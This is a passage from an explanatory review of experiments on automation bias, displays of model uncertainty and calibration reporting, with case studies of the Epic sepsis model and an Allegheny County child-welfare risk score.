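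Even so, wrong advice lowered accuracy at least as much in the group with payment and feedback. That group got 64% of puzzles right without the assistant and 46% when the assistant was set to be wrong, a loss of 18 points. The other group fell from 42% to 31%, a loss of 11 or 12 points. Payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general, so they had more right answers that wrong advice could change.

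People's confidence was again a poor sign of whether their answers were right. In the third experiment, they rated their confidence in each answer separately, and the average was about the same whether the assistant was set to be right or wrong. People who trusted AI more opened the chat more often and followed more of its wrong answers. People with higher scores on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers in the first experiment, but in the second their scores made no clear difference to how often they followed the assistant.

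### Automation bias

Researchers were studying automation bias in cockpits long before chatbots existed. It is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and ignore contrary information, even when that information is right. This leads people to make errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system didn't report it, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it.

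In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students do a simulated flying task that required them to watch several gauges and respond to certain events. Some students also had a computer aid that announced the events. The aid was usually right, but the students knew that it could fail and that the gauges could not. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed that it was wrong.

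Unlike the people with the film questions, these students followed the aid even though they had reliable information in front of them. They probably stopped checking the gauges once the aid seemed to be doing it for them. In a later study by the same team, making people accountable for the result reduced errors of commission. Marcoccia and colleagues cite that study and compare the effect of accountability with the effect of payment in their own experiments.

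People may not know how they will react to an automated warning. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave pilots in a simulator a false warning to shut down an engine. All of them shut it down, although they had insisted in interviews that they would only reduce its power to idle.

Medical specialists are vulnerable too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to put mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first 10, which were practice images, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

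| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were about twice as accurate as the others, but still misjudged more than half the images. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have given the system a good reputation, like the early results in the experiment with two algorithms. The researchers chose how often the system was wrong, so these figures don't show how many mistakes a system would cause in a clinic.

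### When people distrust the machine

In other experiments, people trusted models too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether their pay should depend on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model at work, and so had seen it make mistakes, chose it less often than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it do better than the person. This reluctance, known as algorithm aversion, can do as much harm as overreliance when the model is more accurate than the person who abandons it.

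A more recent experiment found that advice can also make people less sure of themselves. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes the experiment, which Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld published that August. Each of 440 participants had a short conversation with another player and decided how much money to give them. Participants then predicted how much the other player had given, rated their confidence and saw an estimate that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had set this estimate above or below the participant's own prediction. Participants were less confident after seeing the estimate, and confidence fell most among those who rejected it.

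Every participant got advice, so the experiment can't show how much confidence would have fallen if people had been asked twice without advice. Lower confidence can also be justified. Suppose someone is 70% sure of her choice between two options, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. If their errors are independent, the two opinions cancel out and she should now be 50% sure. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, her confidence in her own choice should fall to about 21% and she should switch.

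Some participants used their confidence sensibly when deciding whether to take the advice. Among those whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of people with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of people with high confidence. Confidence made less difference among the other participants.

### Seeing errors, checking answers and judging first

These findings are easier to reconcile if we consider what participants saw in each experiment. The people in Dietvorst's experiments who turned away from the model had seen its mistakes. Participants who answered the film questions got no feedback, so someone could copy six wrong answers and finish with no reason for suspicion. Similarly, Colombatto and Fleming's participants overestimated the robot's confidence most at the start of the experiment and less as they watched it answer.

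Seeing errors doesn't always make people give up on a machine, though. When participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment received payment and feedback, they rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, possibly because they could check the puzzles. For example, anyone who doubts that the ball costs 10 cents can add up the prices. People can't check a forecast until the outcome is known, so someone who loses trust in a forecasting model can do little except use it less. This explanation is a guess, because no single experiment here compared tasks that people can check with tasks they can't.

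Task difficulty also matters. When Colombatto and Fleming's participants had first chosen the wrong image, they were more likely to switch answers on harder trials. On the film questions, people without AI got only about 28% right, so many participants had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the advice.

People's confidence may depend most on whether they form their own answer before they see the machine's. In the money experiment, people had to commit to a prediction before they saw the advice, so they could see at once that the two conflicted. With the film questions and the puzzles, they could read the machine's answer before forming their own. They then had no sign that they would have disagreed, and their confidence went up.

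People also seem to follow advice less when they judge first. When they did so with the striped patterns, they switched in 30% of disagreements, whereas they followed about 80% of the wrong answers to the puzzles, where they saw the advice before answering. But the tasks were very different, and the 80% includes people who would have made the same mistake without advice. A proper test would give the same advice on the same questions and change only whether people answer first. Answering first could help only people who have some basis for an answer. Someone who has never seen the film can only guess what the character drives, and would learn little from seeing that the machine's answer is different.

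## Experiments on whether showing uncertainty improves decisions

The people who copied wrong answers about films saw nothing on the screen that distinguished doubtful answers from reliable ones. An obvious remedy is to show how uncertain the model is. Experiments on this remedy measure three different outcomes, and a good result on one can accompany a bad result on another. Some measure whether people rely on the model more when it is right. Others measure whether people make better decisions than they do with a bare answer. The most demanding test is complementary performance, which *Why not both?* (2023) describes as the person and the model together being more accurate than either is alone.

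Suppose a doctor is right about 80 patients in 100 and a model is right about 95, with all five of its errors among its ten least certain cases. If she sees the certainty scores, accepts the other 90 answers and re-examines those ten patients, her trust follows the model's reliability as closely as it can. This improves on the model alone only if she gets more than five of the ten right, because the model got five right. If she gets eight right, the total rises to 98, but if these patients are hard for her too and she gets only four right, it falls to 94, and she would have done better to follow the model every time.

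### Confidence scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that showing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but didn't make their predictions more accurate. Their 72 participants predicted people's incomes with the help of a model, and some saw its confidence in each prediction. Those who saw it relied on the model more when its confidence was above 80% and were more sceptical when it was below 60%. But their predictions were no more accurate than those of participants who didn't see it, and the person and the model together did no better than the model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, to correct the errors they suspect, people also need enough knowledge that the model lacks. An experiment of this size could also have missed a small improvement.

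A larger experiment did find a small improvement. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) had 445 people judge 40 cases each. Each group judged either a person's income, a borrower's credit risk or whether a student would pass. Some people had no help, some saw a model's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. The prediction alone raised accuracy a lot. Adding the picture raised it slightly further, with a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. People who saw the uncertainty could also better tell when their own answers were right.

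Only seven of the 148 people who saw the model's uncertainty beat the model, compared with two of the 150 who saw just its prediction. These numbers are too small to establish a difference. In a second experiment with 600 people, Marusich and colleagues compared a single probability with a range of probabilities, and a needle with a pattern of dots. Accuracy was about the same with all four displays.

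Marusich and colleagues wanted the uncertainty they displayed to be well calibrated, which many earlier studies hadn't checked. They made 100 slightly altered copies of each case, ran the model on all of them and compared the resulting probabilities with the known answers. As one of their main checks, they report that a Brier score of about 0.25 separates the model's right predictions from its wrong ones, but this is nearly automatic when there are two possible outcomes. A right prediction gives the true answer a probability above 50%, so its squared error is below 0.25, while a wrong prediction has a squared error above 0.25. Even a very overconfident model would pass this check. The experiment therefore shows a small benefit from displaying this model's uncertainty, but doesn't establish how well calibrated that uncertainty was.

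### Overall accuracy or the case at hand

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared several kinds of information about reliability. Their 272 participants saw facts about 40 Californians, such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether each earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants had help from a model that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. Participants had practised on ten other cases, and they learned after every answer whether it was right.

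One group saw only the model's suggestion. Another also read that the model was right 80% of the time, and a third saw the model's confidence in each suggestion. For the last group, the researchers trained a second, simpler model on the first one's mistakes. This second model sorted people by their characteristics, and participants saw how often the first model had been right about similar people.

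| What participants saw | Right answers | Followed right suggestions | Followed wrong suggestions with low confidence | Followed wrong suggestions with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Suggestion only | 79.0% | 92% | 63% | 84% |
| Suggestion and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 94% | 70% | 88% |
| Suggestion and confidence | 82.5% | 96% | 51% | 94% |
| Suggestion and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 96% | 48% | 91% |

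The last three columns show approximate rates for a participant of average age and practice score, calculated from the paper's regression results. "Low" and "high" refer to the model's confidence, and its accuracy on similar people was also low in the low-confidence cases and high in the high-confidence cases.

Telling people the model's overall accuracy made them follow it somewhat more, whether or not it was right, and their scores hardly changed. This makes sense because people can't tell from a figure of 80% which suggestions are wrong. The model's confidence scores and its accuracy on similar people vary from case to case, so people could use them to decide when to follow it.

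Behzad and colleagues report that people shown a model's suggestions with either confidence scores or the model's accuracy on similar people did significantly better than people without a model. But they recruited the people without a model separately instead of assigning them at random, and that comparison also includes the benefit of the suggestions themselves. People shown confidence scores did 3.5 percentage points better than people who saw only the suggestions, and those shown accuracy on similar people did 2.5 points better. With about 55 people in each group, the margin of error for such a difference is about 3.4 points, so the 3.5-point gain is barely distinguishable from chance and the 2.5-point gain can't be distinguished from it.

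The group shown confidence scores may also have reached complementary performance. It averaged 82.5%, compared with 80% for the model and 78% for people working alone. Its lead over the model is again only just larger than its margin of error.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), an article by the same researchers and a new co-author, uses this experiment to advise doctors. It concludes that overall accuracy figures didn't improve decisions and that information about similar past cases did. The original results support this, but they also show that confidence scores did at least as well as similar cases. The results also may not apply in a clinic, because the participants were members of the public guessing incomes.

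### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Behzad and colleagues chose their cases so that the model was confident in half of its wrong suggestions. Displaying the model's confidence reduced the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from about 63% to 51% when the model was not confident, but raised it from about 84% to 94% when the model was confident. These effects roughly cancelled out, so people who saw confidence scores followed almost as many wrong suggestions as people who didn't. Nearly all of their improvement came from following more of the right suggestions.

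The value of that improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a model makes 100 suggestions and 80 are right. At the rates in the table, people who see only the suggestions reject 6 right ones and follow about 15 wrong ones. With confidence scores, they reject 3 right ones and follow slightly more than 14 wrong ones. Errors fall by about a sixth. But if following a wrong suggestion does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm falls by only about 4%.

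The original results don't support Gurney and colleagues' claim that information about similar cases was especially valuable when the model was wrong but confident. When the model made such errors, people who had this information followed its suggestion more often than people who saw only the suggestion (about 91% compared with 84%). They followed it a little less often than people who saw confidence scores, but that difference was well within chance.

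This is the main danger of displaying confidence without checking it first. On Sánchez's document questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, but roughly a fifth of its answers were marked wrong. People shown those percentages would probably follow its wrong answers more often than people shown none. They might eventually learn from feedback to ignore the scores, but Behzad's participants got feedback after every answer and still followed most of the wrong answers shown with high confidence.

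### The spread and shape of a distribution

When the outcome is a number, a model can show a whole curve of possible values. Someone who has her own estimate should then give the model more weight when the curve is narrow. If her error has standard deviation s, the model's has standard deviation m, both are right on average and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the model a weight of

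$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + m^2}.$$

Suppose a person's estimates of monthly rents have an error of $250. If the model's error is $80, she should move her estimate 91% of the way to the model's. If the model's error is also $250, she should move it only halfway.

*When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 190 people that used these two levels of uncertainty. Each participant estimated the rents of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, saw a model's estimate for each and then revised their own, giving 1,330 responses. One group saw only the model's number. The other groups also saw a narrow bell curve, a wide one, a lopsided curve or a curve with two peaks. The researchers drew the curves by hand around the same estimates, so any difference between the groups came from the display.

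People who saw a curve finished $49 closer to the model's estimate, on average, than people who saw only the number. Even the wide curve and the one with two peaks brought them closer. The narrow curve brought them closest, but the evidence that the type of display mattered was weak (p = 0.069). The type of display did clearly affect the 52 participants with a strong background in machine learning, who moved furthest toward the estimate when the curve was narrow. Only 8 to 15 of them saw each display, so this result needs repeating.

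The two-peaked curve gave very little probability to the model's estimate, which lay between the peaks. Moving towards that estimate could still be reasonable, because the mean is the best single guess when the penalty is the square of the error. But someone who knew the neighbourhood might have worked out which peak was more likely.

The experiment can't show whether the curves improved anyone's estimates, because McGrath and colleagues measured agreement with the model and counted its estimates as the true rents when they paid bonuses. For most participants, a picture of the uncertainty seems to have made the model more persuasive, whatever the picture showed. This is a reason to be careful with impressive displays whose accuracy nobody has tested.

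### Whether admitting doubt destroys trust

In the experiments with rents and incomes, people moved their estimates closer to the rent model's when they saw its uncertainty, and confidence scores raised the odds of following the income model by 35% overall. These results give little support to the fear that users will stop trusting a model if they see its uncertainty, which might lead a developer to hide it.

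In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether stating uncertainty makes people trust published facts less. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, a total of 5,780 participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only a little. Most of that fall came from verbal statements that the figure was uncertain, so a numerical range seems safer. However, these participants were reading the news and didn't have to decide whether to follow advice.

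Some displays of uncertainty make people less willing to follow a model. McGrath and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Leffrang and Müller that used forecasts of how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients would need. People followed the forecast less when the graphic showing its uncertainty was more noticeable. That could be good if the forecast deserved less trust. Lower trust does harm only when it makes people reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

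Language models usually express doubt in words. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues studied how readers interpret these words. Participants read a model's answer with its explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They overestimated accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

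The probabilities that the model assigned to its answers were closer to its actual accuracy than the readers' estimates were, and were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers changed the wording to match these probabilities, with phrases such as "I am not sure" for doubtful answers, the readers' estimates came closer to the model's on both measures. But the readers only judged answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have made better decisions when there were consequences. The method also depends on the model's probabilities, because if these are too high, wording that matches them will make readers overconfident too.

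### Turning a set or an interval into an action

A prediction set gives several possible answers to someone who may need to choose one. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomised trial to test whether people can use such sets. Each participant did one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs taken from awkward angles (from 20 options), identifying the emotion in Reddit comments (from 10), or saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to (from 10).

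Some participants had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and the rest saw a prediction set, which was larger when the model was less certain. The researchers designed both kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often. For the photographs, the lists of three contained it about 95% of the time and the prediction sets about 94%, but the sets averaged only 1.7 answers. In all three tasks, people were more accurate with the prediction sets than with the lists of three. The sets didn't always make them faster than people without help.

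Cresswell and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of showing uncertainty, but some of it may come from having fewer answers to choose from. Someone picking at random would be right about 32% of the time with a list of three object names and more than half the time with the prediction sets, provided that none were empty. A set with one answer also reveals the model's best guess, whereas the lists of three didn't show which answer was most likely. The model's best guess for the photographs was right 83% of the time, but no group saw it alone or with a confidence score. The trial therefore can't show that sets are better than a simpler display.

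Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to prediction sets in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. Someone who wants the best average result can use a calibrated probability to calculate what to do. A prediction set doesn't give the probability of each of its members, so there is no single right way to use it. A person may use it to check her own answer, limit the options she considers, or prepare for the worst case.

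These approaches can lead to different actions, and the set alone can't show which is right. Suppose that treating a healthy patient costs 10 and leaving an ill one untreated costs 90, as before, and that the set contains both "ill" and "healthy". A doctor who prepares for the worst will treat the patient, and so will one who considers both equally likely. But a doctor who remembers that only 5% of her patients have the disease may use that figure as this patient's risk. She then expects a cost of 4.5 without treatment and 9.5 with it, so she won't treat.

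People may also misunderstand what a set guarantees. The 95% in a 95% set is an average over many sets, and a particular set may have a much lower chance of containing the right answer. Hullman and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, A, B and C, with prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Someone who sees a 95% set containing only B and C might leave 5% for A and divide the 95% between B and C in proportion to their prior probabilities, which gives B about 63% and C about 32%.

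Despite this objection, people can use sets and intervals for some decisions. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to decide which patients should stay in hospital. For these decisions, it can be enough to know whether a serious condition is in the set. Intervals helped in a game described by McGrath and colleagues, in which players used snow forecasts to decide when to salt roads. Players who saw error bars made more money than players who saw only the best guess, and adding explicit probabilities didn't help them further. Salting a road is a yes-or-no decision with clear costs, so players only needed to judge how likely snow was.

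Hullman and colleagues recommend designing sets around such decisions:

- Researchers should compare people's choices with what different strategies would produce, so that they learn how people use the sets as well as how often they are right.
- They should find out what experts know that the model doesn't, and whether experts notice when conditions have changed.
- They should consider putting usefulness before coverage, for example by choosing the highest coverage that still keeps the sets small enough to use.
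- They should ask users which kinds of sets they want, and perhaps let them query a set about the outcomes that matter to them.

They also expect the gains to be modest. In one image-labelling experiment they cite, prediction sets had their greatest advantage over a list of top answers with scores on unfamiliar kinds of images, where they improved accuracy by only 4 percentage points.

### Why laboratory results may not carry over

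The evidence is strongest for showing people information about the particular case. Confidence scores, accuracy on similar cases and prediction sets of varying size each helped somewhat in at least one experiment, mostly among members of the public doing tasks that need no special training. A general accuracy figure is a poor substitute. The accuracy of the uncertainty also seems to matter more than whether it is shown with a needle or dots. But the tasks differ from professional work in ways that could make the benefits larger or smaller.

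In the experiments on income and credit, people saw only the facts that the model had already used, except that Zhang and colleagues also told some participants the person's marital status. Hullman and colleagues point out that automation should usually give the best decisions in that situation, because a good model makes better use of the same information, so it isn't surprising that few participants beat the model. A doctor may have spoken to the patient or noticed something that isn't in the record, which gives her a better chance of correcting the answers that a confidence score marks as doubtful. But a calibrated score can also mislead her if it doesn't account for what she knows. If 30% of the patients with a certain record are ill, but her patient has a symptom that the record omits, the patient's risk may be much higher than 30%. She needs to combine the score with what she knows,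 and giving participants one extra fact about a stranger is a weak test of whether people can do that.

Most of these experiments also measured how often people answered correctly, which differs from how well they made decisions. Hullman and colleagues point out that a doctor may be right to arrange tests for melanoma even when psoriasis is the more likely diagnosis. If an experiment scored only the diagnosis, her caution would count as an error, so the results could leave out much of the value of knowing the uncertainty.

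Participants also had unusually good conditions for practice. Those in the income, credit and prediction-set experiments saw the correct answer after every case, and Behzad's participants saw ten wrong suggestions in 50, including practice. They had a fair chance to learn what a confidence of 60% meant. If a hospital's model were wrong for an average of one patient in 50, a doctor would see far fewer errors and might not learn about each one for months. She would have to rely much more on whoever had checked the model's confidence beforehand.

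## Studies of practice: what users are told and how deployed models performed

Doctors may well be wrong to assume that someone has checked a model's confidence. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, report that reviews of medical prediction models found that researchers assess ranking ability far more often than calibration. Their example is two British models of cardiovascular risk, tested on 2 million patients. The AUROC was 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, so ranking ability alone would slightly favour NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated the risks. If doctors treated every man aged 35 to 74 whose predicted ten-year risk was at least 20%, they would treat 110 in every 1,000 with QRISK2 and 206 with NICE Framingham.

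### How often researchers report calibration

Several reviews from 2026 counted how many studies of AI for a particular disease assessed calibration. Of 169 studies that used AI to detect or predict chronic kidney disease, only 12 did, according to *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*. *Before Sepsis Strikes* found an explicit calibration analysis in 9 of 45 studies on sepsis after abdominal surgery. The count was 10 of 28 in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection and Prediction of Sarcopenia*, which covers age-related muscle loss, and 31 of 69 in *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* extracted an AUROC from 64 of 75 studies of sepsis patients in intensive care, but found calibration in only 38 of the 75.

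Even studies that assess calibration may report little about it. *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival* covers 156 reports of models for kidney transplants. Of these, 70 assessed calibration, but only 11 gave the intercept or the slope, which show whether the predicted risks are too high overall or too extreme. Van Calster and colleagues describe a heart model with a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on patients in Innsbruck. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low.

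*Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* reports the highest share, with 72.5% of the studies assessing calibration. In the other six reviews, the share was about half or lower. Assessment may be defined differently across the reviews, so small differences between them mean little.

A calibrated risk can still be very uncertain for a particular patient. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, trained 1,000 versions of a heart disease model on resampled copies of the same records. One patient's predicted risk was 55%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points across the versions. Another's was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. Kompa and colleagues suggest getting more information about the second patient before making a decision, but a doctor who saw only "55%" and "65%" couldn't tell that the second estimate was less certain.

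*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* reports that most clinical models give only a single risk estimate, without an interval. Kompa and colleagues examined four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016. None could defer a case to a doctor, and none had its calibration reported.

Buyers of commercial products often lack even more basic information. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 of the summaries that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes for the devices it clears. It found that 323 omitted the study's design and 368 omitted the number of people or cases in it. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, fewer than a fifth had complete public figures for the shares of ill and healthy people they classify correctly, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled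 Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documents of 14 medical AI products, which earned between 6.4% and 60.9% of the available points. The documents for all 14 specified the product's inputs and outputs, but those for only three included when the developer had collected the training data.

These counts of products don't measure calibration. But a hospital that doesn't know how many patients a developer tested a device on can't calculate the margin of error for its reported accuracy, and has even less basis for judging the probability the device gives for one patient.

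### Why developers leave uncertainty out

The economist Charles Manski has criticised a similar habit among people who advise governments. They routinely predict a policy's exact effects and rarely express uncertainty, although their predictions often rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data. Manski calls this "incredible certitude", meaning certainty that isn't credible. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes his explanation that an impatient public rewards simple analyses with unequivocal recommendations. An analyst who says that a tax cut may create anywhere from no jobs to a million may lose the audience to one who predicts half a million.

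Several practices on Manski's list have counterparts in machine learning. Conventional certitude is a prediction that people generally accept as true but that may not be. A hospital may accept a risk score this way because hundreds of others use it. Illogical certitude is a conclusion that rests on a logical error, such as taking a high AUROC as proof that a stated risk of 30% is accurate. Manski also lists premature or exaggerated reporting in the media. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) applies the same account to American arguments about climate change.

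The way researchers compare models also discourages them from reporting uncertainty. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found that more than half of the papers it examined from a large 2023 medical imaging conference gave no uncertainty for their performance figures. Among the FDA summaries that state a sample size, the median is 300. If a model gets 90% of 300 cases right, the 95% interval runs from about 87% to 93%, so a two-point lead over another model could easily be due to chance. Reporting that interval would weaken a researcher's claim to first place. Ranking models by accuracy also gives them no credit for confidence scores that identify their errors.

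Manski's explanation fits sepsis models less well in other ways. Analysts usually can't observe what would have happened under a different policy, but a hospital can often find out within days whether a patient had sepsis. Unjustified certainty about a sepsis model can therefore last only until someone compares its scores with the results.

Users don't always want a single number. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* describes a hospital team that built a model to estimate the risk posed by a rare group of tumours. Because the team couldn't get more data, the radiologists mainly wanted to know how sure they could be about a prediction for a new patient. But the team found prediction uncertainty hard to explain to clinical colleagues, which gives developers another reason to leave it out. Some developers may also fear that admitting doubt will make a product look weak, although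 experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggest that it reduces trust only slightly.

Some researchers may have too little data to assess calibration. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. In the kidney disease review, the studies that assessed calibration often had stronger validation designs too, so the others may have omitted it as part of weaker testing overall. Incentives like those Manski describes probably contribute, but counting the studies that omit calibration can't show how many did so to look more certain.

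### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, developed a model that calculates a sepsis score for each patient every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model's first version, then in use at hundreds of hospitals, on records from the University of Michigan's hospital.

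The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.64, and its calibration was poor. The table, calculated from the published totals, shows the results of alerting at a score of 6 or more.

| Highest score | Stays with sepsis | Stays without sepsis | Share with sepsis |
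|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more (alert) | 843 | 6,128 | 12% |
| Below 6 (no alert) | 1,709 | 29,775 | 5% |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Staff who responded only to the first alert for each patient would have needed to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. (The paper first reported 15, which *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021) corrected.) If they had responded to every alert and looked only for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 examinations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

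By the rule for treatment thresholds, a 12% chance of sepsis still justifies an examination if the benefit of finding a case is more than about seven times the burden of examining someone without sepsis. But the model added little to what the staff already knew. Only 183 of the patients it identified had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, which is one for every 38 alerts. Each unnecessary check also takes staff time from other patients and may slow their response to the next alert.

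Epic itself reported an AUROC of between 0.76 and 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals. It had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model can score well by this standard by identifying patients whom doctors have already recognised, when a warning comes too late to help. The Michigan team used a clinical definition of sepsis and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he didn't call its analysis wrong.

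Epic disputed the study, replying that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would produce fewer false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would also have missed more than the 1,709 cases it missed at a threshold of 6. The AUROC would not have changed, since it covers every possible threshold.

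### What a hospital couldn't learn from the score

A nurse who saw a score of 4 couldn't tell from it that about one in twenty patients whose scores never reached 6 would develop sepsis. If the score rose, she couldn't tell whether the cause was the patient getting worse or an antibiotic that a doctor had just ordered, because the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. She also couldn't tell from the score that the training data used billing codes to define sepsis.

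A hospital could follow up its patients to learn how many at each score had sepsis. Otherwise, it had to rely on Epic's confidential information sheet. In ContagionLive's *Evaluation of sepsis prediction tool raises questions about proprietary tools*, one of the study's authors said it is hard to know how much to trust such a sheet without an independent evaluation.

An error bar on each score might not have helped much. If Epic had calculated it from the same training records, it would have measured the uncertainty about who would get a billing code for sepsis, without revealing the mismatch between that code and the illness.

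Evaluations elsewhere had very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs for the first version ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that in two county emergency departments, the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases and only 7.6% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The median warning time was zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A hospital with many very ill patients therefore had particular reason to run its own test of the model.

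Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time an independent test broadly supported its figures. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

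Most alerts from the new version were still false. When the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If the Michigan hospital had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Staff therefore can't rely on another hospital's experience to interpret an alert. The difference in thresholds doesn't prove that the scores are miscalibrated, because the right threshold also depends on the mix of patients.

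Epic also advises hospitals to disregard the new version's scores in the first hour of care for patients who don't yet have a blood count, because those scores vary too much. In Michigan, 30% of the sepsis cases arose in that period, and the researchers left them out of the accuracy figures. Withholding an unreliable score is a simple form of deferral and is safer than displaying it. But staff have to know that a missing score means the risk is unknown, or they may assume it is low.

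### Call workers who resisted faulty scores

A wrong score does less harm when the person who sees it has other good information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible neglect or abuse, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a model that turns hundreds of facts from public records into a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the chance that the county will remove the child from home or that someone will report the child again. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory, but a worker could decline it with a supervisor's approval.

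A technical fault then caused database queries to return zeros for parts of a family's history, so the model calculated the risk as though those events had never happened. Most scores stayed close to their correct values, but some were far too low and others too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

The workers took some account of the model. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that it would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. Yet they often departed from scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, but only about 30% of the others. They seem to have had good reason, because the county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores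 had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

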